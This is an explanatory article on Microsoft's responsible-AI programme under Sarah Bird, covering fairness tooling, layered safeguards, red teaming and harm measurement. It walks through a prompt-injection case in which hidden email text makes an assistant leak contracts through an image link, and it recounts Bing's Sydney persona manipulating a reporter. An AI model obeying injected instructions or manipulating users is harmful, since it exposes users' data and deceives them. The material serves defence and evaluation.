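# Sarah Bird and Microsoft's responsible-AI programme: fairness tools, generative-AI safeguards and controls for agents

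## Bird's career and the Fairlearn fairness toolkit

Sarah Bird is a computer scientist and Microsoft's chief product officer of responsible AI, the company's name for its principles, internal rules and engineering work meant to make AI systems fair, safe, secure and accountable. She leads the engineering work. According to Microsoft's profile *Sarah Bird*, her team looks for emerging risks, creates ways to test for them and builds controls, both for Microsoft's own products and for customers who build on its platform. In *Is Responsible AI Possible?* (2025), an interview on Syntax, a podcast for web developers, she called the term "responsible AI" "a little bit problematic" because responsibility lies with the people who develop and use the technology, not with the software.

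The Office of Responsible AI, led by Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, handles policy. Microsoft Research does most of the research. Its FATE group (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) studies the "complex societal implications" of AI, according to Microsoft Research's *FATE*. Hanna Wallach, a scientist in the group, also leads the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, an applied team that Microsoft says concentrates on evaluating and measuring generative AI. Bird's engineers turn the rules and the research into software. These roles overlap, as Bird also helped to found FATE and contributed to the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for teams that build or deploy AI.

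Several terms recur throughout this work. A large language model is an AI system that is trained on text and answers by predicting likely continuations. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions over several steps on a user's behalf. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model ignore its safety rules. Prompt injection hides instructions in a document, web page or tool result, and a model may obey them as if they came from the user. Red teaming is probing a system for failures, before or after release.

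Bird started in hardware. As a student at the University of Texas she joined a work programme at IBM and, at 19, helped to design the processor of the Xbox 360 games console, according to Alcalde's *Meet the Woman in Charge of Responsible AI at Microsoft* (2024). An online career profile, *Sarah Bird*, instead mentions an internship at Microsoft, where she improved the factory tests for the console's processors, though both accounts may be true. Her doctorate at Berkeley, under the Turing Award winner David Patterson among others, was about operating systems, which divide a computer's resources between the programs running on it. Bird used convex optimization, a family of methods for finding the best solution within stated limits, to let the system adjust this division itself. Fairlearn later involved a similar problem, that of getting the best performance from a model while keeping some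 other quantity within limits.

She then joined Microsoft Research in New York as a postdoctoral researcher and worked on reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from the results. Her team asked potential customers how they would use it, and some wanted to interview people automatically. Bird told Syntax that this was when she thought "maybe you could, but should you?"

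After a year advising a Microsoft executive, Bird moved to Facebook. In a 2019 TWIML AI Podcast interview, *Responsible AI in Practice with Sarah Bird (Transcript)*, she said that at Facebook she started ONNX, a common format for moving models between software frameworks, and helped make the PyTorch framework ready for production use. TWIML's profile *Sarah Bird* credits her with co-founding MLSys, a research conference on machine-learning systems originally called SysML. She returned to Microsoft in 2019 and later led the cross-company team responsible for the safety work on the new Bing.

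The better date for FATE's founding is 2016, although Mukherjee (2026), in *‘Evaluation is one of the most important tools’*, a write-up of a podcast, gives 2017. Bird places the founding in her postdoctoral period, before her year as an adviser, and *Sarah Bird* has her joining Facebook in 2017. Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* records that Kate Crawford, Bird and Wallach already had a joint project on the ethics of automated experiments in February 2016. An early job notice from Microsoft Research's *FATE*, seeking a researcher to start in July 2017, called it "a new group". The 2017 date probably reflects when the group became visible and began to hire.

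### The Decision Service and who pays for experiments

Bird's main project at Microsoft Research was the Decision Service. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) presented it as the first general system for learning to make decisions based on context. For example, a news site must choose a top story for each visitor. It has some information about the visitor (the context), shows an article (the action) and records whether the visitor clicks (the reward), but it can't record whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different article. A site that always shows the article it currently rates highest therefore collects evidence only about that article, however much data it gathers.

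The Decision Service gets round the problem by sometimes choosing at random. Its work runs in a loop of four steps:

1. Explore. The software usually follows its current policy, a rule that matches visitors to articles, but with a set probability it picks an article at random.
2. Log. It records the context, the action, the reward and the probability with which it chose that action.
3. Learn. It uses these records to find a better policy.
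4. Deploy. It puts the new policy to work, and the loop begins again.

The recorded probability makes the data usable. Suppose the software had a one in four chance of showing a certain article, showed it, and got a click. On about three similar occasions it will have shown something else, so this click has to stand for four. In general, the estimated value of a policy π from N records is

V(π) = (1/N) × Σ 1{π(x) = a} × r/p

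where x is the context, a the action, r the reward and p the probability. The term in braces equals 1 when the policy would have chosen the action that the software actually took, and 0 otherwise. One log can in this way score any number of policies, including policies that nobody has ever run. An ordinary A/B test, which splits live traffic between two versions, needs fresh traffic for each new candidate. Agarwal and colleagues put the saving at a billion policies for the data that 21 A/B tests would take.

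All this depends on a correct log, which is easy to get wrong. Editors at MSN, Microsoft's news site, sometimes locked a breaking story into the top slot. If a system logged the editors' story with the probability of the algorithm's choice, the error would carry into every later estimate. To prevent this, the Decision Service records its choice at the moment it makes it. ("Technical debt" in the paper's title means the problems that such shortcuts cause in the long run.) As a safeguard, operators can use the same arithmetic to compare a running policy with a safe baseline in real time and go back to the baseline if the new policy does worse.

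On MSN's homepage, the service made a third of its choices at random and deployed a new model every five minutes. In a two-week test, clicks on one part of the page were more than 25% higher than with the editors' ordering, and 5.3% higher on a part with ten times the traffic. Microsoft later turned the system into a commercial product called Personalizer.

Showing a reader a random top story does little harm, but the same technique could do much more harm in transport or medicine. Bird examined this problem with Solon Barocas, Crawford, Fernando Diaz and Wallach in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016). The paper applied three principles from the ethics of research on human subjects: respect for persons (protect users' autonomy), beneficence (minimize their risk) and justice (distribute the risk fairly). Justice is the least familiar of the three in software. A navigation service that wants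 to know whether a back road is quicker has to send some drivers down it. If the road is slow, those drivers lose time so that later drivers can save it, and the method does not ensure that the drivers who lose time are the ones who later benefit. Bird and colleagues considered the problem urgent because it affects services that many people depend on, such as transport and healthcare. They wrote that the risks had received too little attention, even though trials of such techniques were already under way "on a massive scale". They also warned that some common remedies do not work well for these systems.

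*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, a 2021 paper, supports this worry with a small mathematical example. It has two groups of users and three options. Both groups can use option 1, but only group A can use option 2 and only group B can use option 3. Suppose the options are worth 4, 5 and 8 points respectively. The system has to try option 1 often enough to learn that it is the worst, and each trial loses 1 point for a user in group A or 4 points for a user in group B. Minimizing the total loss therefore means running every trial on group A, so that group bears the entire loss even though both groups benefit from what the system learns and no one intended to treat them unequally.

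In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) built on a stylized version of the 2016 paper's driving-directions case. They measured how much worse a minority does than it would under the best possible choices. With a standard algorithm, that loss can stay constant if the minority uses the system alone, but grow with the square root of the number of users once the majority joins. A slight change to the example reverses the result. They proved that no algorithm can achieve the better of the two outcomes in every case. However, they also found that if users' circumstances vary enough, a system can skip deliberate experiments, always take the option that currently looks best, and almost entirely avoid the harm to the minority.

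### How Fairlearn measures and reduces gaps

Prediction models can make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit that measures these differences and helps to reduce them. It began in 2018 as code to accompany a research paper on fair classification, which Bird did not co-write. She did co-write the toolkit's original white paper, Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), with Wallach, Kathleen Walker and Miroslav Dudík, the technical lead. The project has governed itself since 2021. In *Fairlearn* (2023), its current maintainers, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, thank Bird among others for "critical contributions" to the initial project. Microsoft says that she led the product development, which fits the record better than crediting her with inventing the algorithms.

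The research team had expected people to want the algorithm. But when they took the code to companies, they found that practitioners usually had a more basic need to find out whether their model treated groups differently at all. Assessment therefore became a central part of the toolkit.

Microsoft's white paper distinguishes five kinds of harm. A system can allocate opportunities unfairly, as when a tool that screens CVs puts women at a disadvantage. It can work less well for some people, as when face recognition fails on certain skin tones. It can also reinforce stereotypes, insult people, or show too many or too few members of a group. Fairlearn addresses the first two kinds, and the others only where they follow from those two.

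To assess a model, a developer supplies the true outcomes, the model's predictions and each person's group. The software calculates a chosen measure, such as the error rate, for each group and compares the results. One standard comparison, demographic parity, requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group. Another, equalized odds, requires that rate to match across groups among people who merit a favourable decision and, separately, among people who do not.

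An invented lender shows how far apart these can lie. It has 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 70 | 50 | |
| Approved | 60 | 42 | |
| Approved and would repay | 56 | 35 | |
| Approval rate, all applicants | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| Approval rate, those who would repay | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Approval rate, those who would not repay | 13.3% | 14% | 0.7 points |

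The gap is 18 points by demographic parity and 10 points among repayers. The 10-point gap is hard to defend on business grounds, because everyone it concerns would have repaid the loan. Closing the 18-point gap is harder to justify. If the lender raised group B to 60 approvals, at least 10 would go to people who would not repay, because the group has only 50 repayers. If it instead cut group A to 42 approvals, at least 28 of A's 70 repayers would go without a loan, and A's repayers would be approved at a lower rate than B's are now.

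Equalized odds avoids that problem but leaves a gap between the groups' overall approval rates. If the lender approved B's repayers and non-repayers at exactly A's rates, about 47 people in group B would get loans, and the gap would still be 13 points. About 93% of A's approved borrowers would repay, compared with 86% of B's. As long as the groups repay at different rates, a lender that makes any loans cannot equalize all of these rates at once, however good its predictions are.

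In practice, a lender does not know which of the people it refused would have repaid. It sees outcomes only for the loans it made, just as the news site sees clicks only for the articles it showed. The lender can fill in the table's approvals, and in time the repayments on them, from its own records. But it can only estimate how many of all its applicants would repay, and therefore the approval rates in the last two rows.

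Once a developer has chosen a measure, Fairlearn offers several ways to shrink the gap. The simplest leaves the trained model as it is and sets a different cut-off score for each group. The lender might approve B's applicants at a lower score than A's so that approval rates match among those who repay. To do this, the lender must know each applicant's group when it decides, but it may not have that information, and in some fields the law forbids using it.

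The other main method, called reduction, changes how the model is trained. Suppose the developer wants the share of repayers whom the model wrongly refuses, now 20% in A and 30% in B, to differ by no more than 2 points. The algorithm trains a model, measures the gap and, if it is too wide, gives more weight to the examples of B's repayers, so that refusing one of them counts as a more serious mistake. It repeats these steps and, after 10 to 20 rounds, arrives at a model that meets the limit with as little loss of accuracy as it can achieve. The finished model does not need anyone's group as an input. Microsoft's white paper calls it "at first glance, surprising" that reweighting and retraining are enough, though there is a mathematical theory behind the method. The guarantee applies to the training data, so a careful developer measures the gap again on new applicants.

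Weerts and colleagues describe two later additions. One transforms the data before training to remove any correlation between the inputs and people's groups. The other trains a second model to predict people's groups from the first model's output, and trains the first model until the second can no longer do so.

In one credit model, improving fairness reduced accuracy very little. A white paper by Microsoft (2020), prepared with the accounting firm EY, describes a model that predicted defaults and led to uneven results for men and women, although sex was not among its inputs. Fairlearn cut the disparity from 8 percentage points to 1, with no statistically significant effect on the lender's costs. This is encouraging, but it is only one model, and in the invented example above, full demographic parity would plainly reduce accuracy.

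Bird acknowledged the toolkit's limits when she presented it in 2019. She told the TWIML AI Podcast that evening out a model's results for men and women does nothing about age, and that the models that look best on gender "might be all over the place" on age.

A more basic objection is that no metric can determine what is fair. The table gives three correctly calculated measures of how unequal the lender's decisions are, but whether a bank owes equal treatment to all applicants or only to those who would repay is a moral and legal question. The Fairlearn white paper likewise says that no single definition of fairness suits every setting and that nobody can fully "debias" a system. Weerts and colleagues add that the right choice may sometimes be not to deploy the system. They also keep legal terms out of their documentation, because passing a fairness metric is different from complying with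 discrimination law. Bird advised starting with the field where the system will be used and asking its experts, including the legal department, what fairness means there. She did not want a tool that developers would run once and forget after it showed a passing result.

These are good answers to the charge that Fairlearn pretends to settle moral questions, but they are weaker on who chooses the measure. A lender that wanted to look good could report only the 0.7-point gap and call its model nearly even-handed without saying anything false. The toolkit would calculate that figure just as it would the others, so only a rule about which measures a company must report, or an outsider with access to the data, could prevent this.

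### From loan decisions to open-ended text

In 2019, Bird and colleagues from Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn gave tutorials on fairness in machine learning at several computing conferences. The presenters used cases from industry and urged companies to consider fairness from the start of a product's design instead of patching a finished model.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Dashboard, released in 2021, follows the same thinking. It is separate from the dashboard that came with the first versions of Fairlearn, and it combines group metrics with other tools for inspecting a model. The invented lender could use it to investigate the 10-point gap. An error analysis might show that most of the wrongly refused repayers in group B have short credit histories. An explanation tool would estimate how heavily the model relies on credit history, and a counterfactual search would find the smallest change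 to an application that would have turned a refusal into an approval. Once the cause of the gap is known, a developer can work on it, perhaps by collecting better data.

All of these tools suit models that give a score or a yes or no. The method needs a true outcome, a prediction and a group, and all three cause difficulties when a large language model writes free text. Free text may have no true outcome to check against. For example, a chatbot asked to write reference letters for a man and a woman may call the man brilliant and the woman kind. Neither letter is incorrect, so there is no error rate to compare. The prediction is now several paragraphs long and may differ each time. The group is also harder to identify. A loan file may record the applicant's sex, but a chatbot often has no information about its user, and its output may insult somebody other than the user.

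The choice of test cases also matters more for chatbots. A bank can measure its model on last year's applicants, but people can type anything into a chatbot, so the measured rate of bad answers depends heavily on which questions the testers thought to ask. Fairlearn's white paper also excluded stereotypes and insults, the harms most typical of text, from its scope.

Testers can still compare groups by sending a model pairs of requests that differ only in a name or a pronoun, then grading the answers. But someone first has to write down what makes an answer bad, and a person or another model then has to apply that description thousands of times. The grader can also make mistakes, and may make them more often with one group's language than another's.

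## The layers of protection around a generative-AI product

Microsoft faced the problem of open-ended text publicly in February 2023, when it released Bing Chat, a search assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and since renamed Copilot. Bird led the safety team. Safety testing had started in late summer 2022, when testers at Microsoft and OpenAI tried to get harmful answers out of the model on its own. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), experts then red-teamed the product itself over several rounds before a limited group of users could try it.

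Some of those users soon received hostile or erratic replies. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes a chat in which Bing insisted the year was still 2022 and told the user who disagreed, "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot." In another, a persona called Sydney tried to persuade the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Microsoft found that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model.

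Microsoft responded by limiting chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn was one question and one reply, and users who reached the session limit had to clear the conversation and start again. The company said most people found their answer within five turns. But users asked for longer chats, and within days it raised the limits to six and 60, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. The cap was crude, but it ended conversations before the model drifted, so it worked without anyone having to know why the drift happened.

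Months of testing had missed this. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that such long sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and that it was running a public preview to find them. This is a good argument for releasing a product in stages, but a weaker excuse for the gap in the tests, since the length of a conversation is one of the easiest things to vary.

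Microsoft had a worse incident in March 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman on Twitter. Tay soon praised Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. In an August 2023 interview, CTech's *Bird's eye view*, Bird called Tay "a very important learning experience". She said that Bing "was not fully tested until it reached the users", and that her team had therefore designed it to be changed quickly. Every day they reviewed examples that people had shared, looked for patterns and adjusted the system, for instance by rewriting the system message, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. When CTech asked about Sydney, she said that researchers and linguists were still working out when a chatbot may behave like a human. She discussed both incidents again in TWIML AI's *How Microsoft Scales Testing and Safety for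 Generative AI with Sarah Bird* (2024), which also covered layered defences as a way to respond quickly to unforeseen behaviour.

### One email and four layers

Bird's case for layers starts from the model's weakness. "You can't rely on the model alone," she told Davalos (2024), in *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff*, because jailbreaks are "an inherent weakness of the model technology". Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps* sets out four layers. They are the model with its own safety training, a safety system of separate classifiers around it, the system message together with the source material, and the user interface. The first two are much the same from one product to the next, while developers have to design the other two for each application. (Microsoft's names for the layers vary. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible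 AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* calls the last two "application" and "positioning" and counts most interface design under the former.)

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarize an email from a supplier. The email ends with instructions, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to look up the worker's recent contracts and put their contents into the web address of an image. Microsoft (2025) describes attacks of this type. If the assistant complies, the worker's browser sends the contents to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image, without the worker clicking anything.

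The safety system acts first. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, scans the email before the model receives it. If it detects the hidden instructions, the application can refuse to continue. But Prompt Shields may miss them.

The application then joins the system message, the worker's request and the email into one text. The system message tells the model to summarize the email and ignore any instructions inside it. Because the model takes in everything as a single stream of text, a technique called Spotlighting makes the email easier to distinguish by putting markers around it, inserting a symbol between its words or encoding it. Ken Archer, a Microsoft product manager, told Ho in *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks* that prompt attacks exploit models' inability to tell a user's instructions from source material.

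The next layer is the model, which may ignore the hidden text because of its training, or may follow it and write a summary with the image link at the end. The safety system checks this answer too, but a filter for hate or violence will not flag a list of contract terms.

The remaining layer is the interface. If the application refuses to load images from unknown addresses, the contracts don't reach the attacker. Microsoft added a block of this kind after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported the weakness. If the hidden text had instead asked Copilot in Outlook to message the attacker, Copilot would have produced only a draft, and the worker would have had to send it. The company can also limit in advance which files the assistant may open.

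Microsoft calls defences like the image block deterministic, because they guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Prompt Shields, system messages and Spotlighting are probabilistic and only make an attack less likely to succeed. The company says it expects some injections to get through and tries to design its products so that those injections do no harm.

Extra layers help less when they fail on the same attacks. Suppose that each of two layers misses 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 hidden instructions, 100 get past the first layer. If the second layer's misses have nothing to do with the first's, it lets through 10 of those 100, and 1% of all attacks succeed. If half of what passes the first layer also passes the second, 50 attacks succeed, or 5%. In general,

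P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

A developer has to test the layers together, because testing them one at a time would not show the difference. In the worse case, the second layer misses 50 of the 100 attacks that beat the first layer and 50 of the 900 that did not, which is still only 10% overall.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, somebody who sends 100 independent variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. At 5%, the chance is above 99%. When Microsoft ran LLMail-Inject, a public contest in attacking such defences, just over 800 participants produced more than 370,000 prompts, or about 460 each.

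Two layers are most likely to miss the same attack if both depend on language models, since wording that misleads one may well mislead the other. A rule against loading unknown images does not depend on wording, so it probably adds more protection than another classifier would. But the rule closes only one route, and Microsoft had to block certain untrusted links separately.

### What each tool checks

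Microsoft sells the same safeguards to customers who build on its platform. It announced several of them in March 2024, in a blog post that Dark Reading's *Microsoft Beefs Up Defenses in Azure AI* attributes to Bird. Many names have changed since then. Azure AI Studio, where developers built their applications, is now Microsoft Foundry, and "content filters" are now "guardrails". Azure AI Content Safety is now part of Foundry Safety, which also includes red-teaming tools and controls for agents. Prompt Shields has kept its name. It became generally available in September 2024, according to Shao (2024) in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*.

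| Tool | Input | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Safety | Text or images from the user or the model | A severity level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | General release in 2023, now in Foundry Safety |
| Prompt Shields | The user's prompt, documents and tool results | Whether it detected an attack, and whether it blocked it | General release in 2024, now in Foundry Safety |
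| Groundedness detection | An answer and its source material | Passages that the material does not support | Preview in 2024, now in Foundry Safety |
| Safety system messages | A template that the developer adapts | Instructions for the model | Announced in 2024 |
| Risk and safety monitoring | The filters' decisions over time | Charts of blocked content and reports on users | Preview in 2024 |

Content Safety rates each text or image as safe, low, medium or high in each category. The customer sets a threshold, and the system flags or blocks everything at that level or above. By default, Microsoft blocks text rated medium or higher and images rated low or higher. Microsoft's guide to these settings wrongly labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive". A low threshold blocks mild content as well as severe, so a school administrator who relied on the labels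 to choose the strictest filter would get the weakest.

The levels are also hard to apply. Microsoft lists history and education among the safe contexts for violent terms, but it also assigns a medium violence level to historical references to the Holocaust that do not endorse it. Under the second rule, the default filter would block a pupil's ordinary question about the Holocaust. Microsoft has trained and tested the text models in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others. Speakers of other languages may therefore get less protection or more false alarms, the kind of gap between groups that Fairlearn measures.

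Prompt Shields gives a yes or no instead of a level. It checks the user's prompt for attempts to override the rules, such as a request to play a character without restrictions, and it checks documents for hidden commands. Checking documents is difficult because ordinary emails often contain instructions. "Send the signed contract to our lawyer by Friday" could be a normal request to a colleague or an attack on an assistant that can send files.

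Microsoft says Prompt Shields raises fewer false alarms because it considers context. For customers who still get too many, the company suggests logging suspected attacks without blocking them, or exempting trusted sources from the scan. Both options are risky, since a logged attack still reaches the model and an attacker may have taken over a trusted colleague's account. The classifier learns from known techniques, so new ones are more likely to get past it, and outside testers have bypassed classifiers of this kind, including Prompt Shields. Spotlighting, an additional defence, is still in preview and off by default. It also makes documents longer and therefore more expensive to process.

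Groundedness detection looks for answers that go beyond their sources. It does not check whether an answer is true. If an email gives the wrong date for a meeting, a summary that repeats the date is grounded, while one that silently corrects it is not. The tool also offers little protection against a dishonest source, because a summary that repeats a fraudulent bank account number from an email is still grounded.

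The tool is more useful when a chatbot misreads a sound source. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false sexual-harassment accusation against the law professor Jonathan Turley, who wrote a newspaper column about the falsehood. Bing then repeated the accusation and cited his column among its sources, CTech reports. A reader might have taken the link as confirmation, but comparing Bing's answer with the column should have exposed the mistake. Bird told CTech that Bing still made errors and that her team was trying to minimise them. In September 2024 Microsoft added a feature that rewrites ungrounded passages. Bird praised that month's new features but said that safety would need continuing effort, according to Alcalde.

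Safety system messages take little effort to add, and developers can start from templates that Microsoft Research wrote. In the March 2024 announcement, Microsoft said that even small changes to a system message can significantly affect an application's quality and safety. Developers therefore have a reason to start from a tested template, but they have to test it again if they edit it.

Risk and safety monitoring shows how much the filters block, in which categories and at what severity. It also identifies users who repeatedly send harmful requests. In The Verge's *Microsoft's new safety system can catch hallucinations in its customers' AI apps*, Bird said that administrators could use these reports to tell their own red teamers from malicious users. But the charts are based on the filters' decisions, so they leave out attacks the filters miss, and a month with few blocked requests doesn't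 necessarily mean there were few attacks.

### Image generators and election deepfakes

In 2023 people used Bing's image generator to make pictures of Nintendo's Mario flying a plane towards the Twin Towers. The character, the plane and the towers are each harmless, but the combination is offensive. Bird identified this type of weakness in Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, saying that further work would improve the detection of objectionable combinations of images and text, which separate checks can miss.

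A more serious case followed in January 2024, when sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. The news site 404 Media traced some of them to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, a free image generator. Microsoft said it had been unable to reproduce the explicit images, but it tightened its prompt filters.

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager, had already warned the company in December 2023 that he had found a way round the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Designer. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, and both companies later said that his technique did not bypass their safety systems. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law. Jones said that the tool, by then called Copilot Designer, added sexualized images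 of women to pictures made from harmless requests, such as one for a car accident. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and in the meantime to warn users and stop rating the app as suitable for everyone.

Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for them. Within days it began blocking some of the prompts Jones had cited. Neither step fully resolves the complaint in his March letters. If an innocent request produces a sexualized picture, the user hasn't bypassed any safeguard, and blocking the prompt removes one example but leaves the fault in the model. Checking the finished image would be a better remedy.

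The Verge's article, published later that month, listed the celebrity fakes among the controversies that Microsoft's new tools might help to avoid. The reporter made that connection. Bird's comments were about Azure customers, who could now simulate attacks on their applications and "get a score and see the outcomes". She did not discuss Jones in them. The new tools were also not an obvious fix for Designer, since groundedness detection works on text and Prompt Shields does not judge whether a picture is explicit.

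In February 2024, an election year in many countries, Microsoft and 19 other technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising reasonable precautions against deceptive AI content about candidates and voting. Microsoft also offered political campaigns Content Credentials, signed data attached to an image or video that records where it came from, and gave candidates a web page for reporting deepfakes. These commitments came from the company rather than from Bird, although Alcalde describes work against deepfakes, misinformation and propaganda as part of her team's job. Credentials can help a campaign prove that a video is its own, but they are much less useful for exposing fakes, because forgers will not attach them and many genuine videos have none.

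### Who sets the threshold

Filters miss some attacks and block some harmless content. When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the attacks caught. Suppose a company receives a million emails, of which 100 contain hidden instructions. A classifier that catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other emails will raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 111 for every attack it catches. The company can raise the threshold for an alarm, but the classifier will then miss more attacks.

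A content filter can hurt the same person by blocking too much or too little. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from somebody who is struggling after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. A filter with a low threshold would block the message, while one with a medium threshold would pass it to the model, which might help or might answer badly. Correcting one fault can also create another. In February 2024, Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate images after Google had adjusted it to reduce bias.

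Bird thinks customers should set the threshold for their own products, since a gaming platform will want different rules about violent language from a classroom. She acknowledged to The Verge that people worry about Microsoft and other companies deciding what is appropriate, and said her team had therefore let customers switch filters for hate speech or violence on and off. A school authority, for example, knows more than Microsoft about what its pupils should be able to read. South Australia's education department used Content Safety for EdChat, a chatbot it tested with nearly 1,500 students in eight secondary schools. Simon Chapman, the department's director of digital architecture, said it could not have moved so fast without Content Safety.

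But Bird also told The Verge that customers "don't all have deep expertise in prompt injection attacks or hateful content". Those without it will often keep the default settings, which leaves the choice with Microsoft. Customer choice also doesn't protect people who are not customers. The celebrities in the fake images could not change any settings, and Microsoft itself chose the filters in Designer, its own product. On Pioneers of AI's *How Microsoft is democratizing safe AI*, Bird said that academics and regulators should help to set the standard for how people use AI. That would leave room for a legal minimum that neither Microsoft nor its customers could switch off.

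## Red teaming and automated measurement of harm

Customers and regulators need to know how often a system fails before they can set a sensible threshold. According to Mukherjee, Bird said in an early 2026 episode of the CAIO Connect podcast, *Why Evaluators Will Define The Future of AI*, that evaluation is "one of the most important tools" and "still one of the hardest problems", and that she had been saying so for a long time.

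Evaluation includes red teaming, which finds ways a system can fail, and measurement, which estimates how often it does. In the earlier example of the supplier's email, a red teamer needs to make the assistant leak the contracts only once to prove that it can. Finding out whether this happens once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand takes many more tests, and someone has to decide which attempts are typical. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists the two as separate steps, "Map" and "Measure".

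### What the AI Red Team does

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is separate from Bird's team, was formed in 2018. By October 2024 it had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team first looked for security flaws and has increasingly looked for harmful content as well. It only identifies risks. Product teams fix them, and partner teams run the standard safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

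Bird told Pioneers of AI that when Microsoft gets a new AI technology, the red team gets access first so that work on tests and safeguards can start early. But Microsoft ships thousands of AI features a year, too many for experts to work on each one. It expects teams building a standard feature to run the required tests themselves, and Bird's colleagues may see the result only at a final release review.

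Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from what a system can do and where people will use it, because the same model is riskier when it summarizes patient records than when it helps with a short story. They found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that testers who examine only the model miss faults in the product around it. They also test what happens to users who mean no harm, and consider it probably worse for such a user to receive harmful content than for an attacker to receive the same content. For this reason, the team has studied how chatbots answer people in distress and is writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

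In another operation, the team asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's sex. They generated 50 images for each prompt and counted the men and women by hand. These counts were already a small-scale measurement, with a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way, so they could reveal a strong stereotype but not a slight one.

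When a red team finds a harmful answer, it usually doesn't know how likely the answer is to recur, why the model gave it or which other prompts would produce it. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed industry cases and research and argued that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming cannot replace benchmarks and will never be complete, so the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. But they describe five cases without reporting how many failures the team found or how many the product teams fixed, so readers cannot judge how much safer the products became.

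### Turning findings into repeatable tests

The red team's open-source tool, PyRIT, generates many variants of a tester's idea and scores the responses. In April 2025 Microsoft built it into a product for customers, the AI Red Teaming Agent. According to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the agent simulates a hostile user, grades each reply and reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a forbidden result.

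That rate measures the whole application, including any content filter. In one example on its developer blog, Microsoft scanned the same application running on each of three older models. The attack success rate was 0% with GPT-4o mini, 2% with a small Llama model and 12.5% with a small Hermes model. However, GPT-4o mini ran on Azure behind a content filter that caught many of the attacks, and the other two had no Azure filter. The blog's author expected GPT-4o mini to score 0% without the filter too, but did not test this.

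In November 2025 Microsoft extended the product to agents, with more than 20 attack strategies. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tested PyRIT on agents and reported in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* that it was strong on automated, multi-turn testing but limited in tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long tasks. These gaps are serious because an agent can take several steps that look harmless but together do damage.

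RAMPART, which Microsoft released in May 2026, brings the same techniques to the engineers who build an agent. They turn a red-team finding or a past incident into a test that runs again whenever somebody changes the agent. The test checks what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what happened as a result. RAMPART's most mature tests are for prompt injection. Because a model may behave differently each time, RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a rule such as "safe in at least 80 percent of runs", an example from Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*.

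A test with an element of chance can miss a regression, so Microsoft's claim that a problem covered in this way "never silently regresses" is too strong. If a team requires 16 safe runs out of 20, an agent that is safe only 70% of the time will still pass about one time in four. That 80% standard would also be far too lax for an agent that might send company files to a stranger. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs are unsafe, a team needs about 300 runs without a failure.

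### Measuring harm with simulated conversations

Bird co-wrote an early attempt to automate measurement with Wallach and 15 other Microsoft colleagues. Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, used language models to test other language models, in four steps:

1. Experts on a particular harm write templates for a simulated user, with blanks for details such as a name and a topic.
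2. One model plays this user and holds a conversation with the system under test.
3. Another model, the LLM judge, grades the conversation against written guidelines. These define the harm, give graded examples and state what counts as a defect.
4. Software calculates the defect rate.

defect rate = conversations that meet the definition of a defect / all conversations tested

For example, the experts might grade violent content from 1 to 10 and count 7 or above as a defect. If 30 of 1,000 conversations score 7 or above, the defect rate is 3%. Lowering the threshold to 6 could raise the rate without any change in the system, so the defect rate depends on a policy decision as well as on the model's behaviour.

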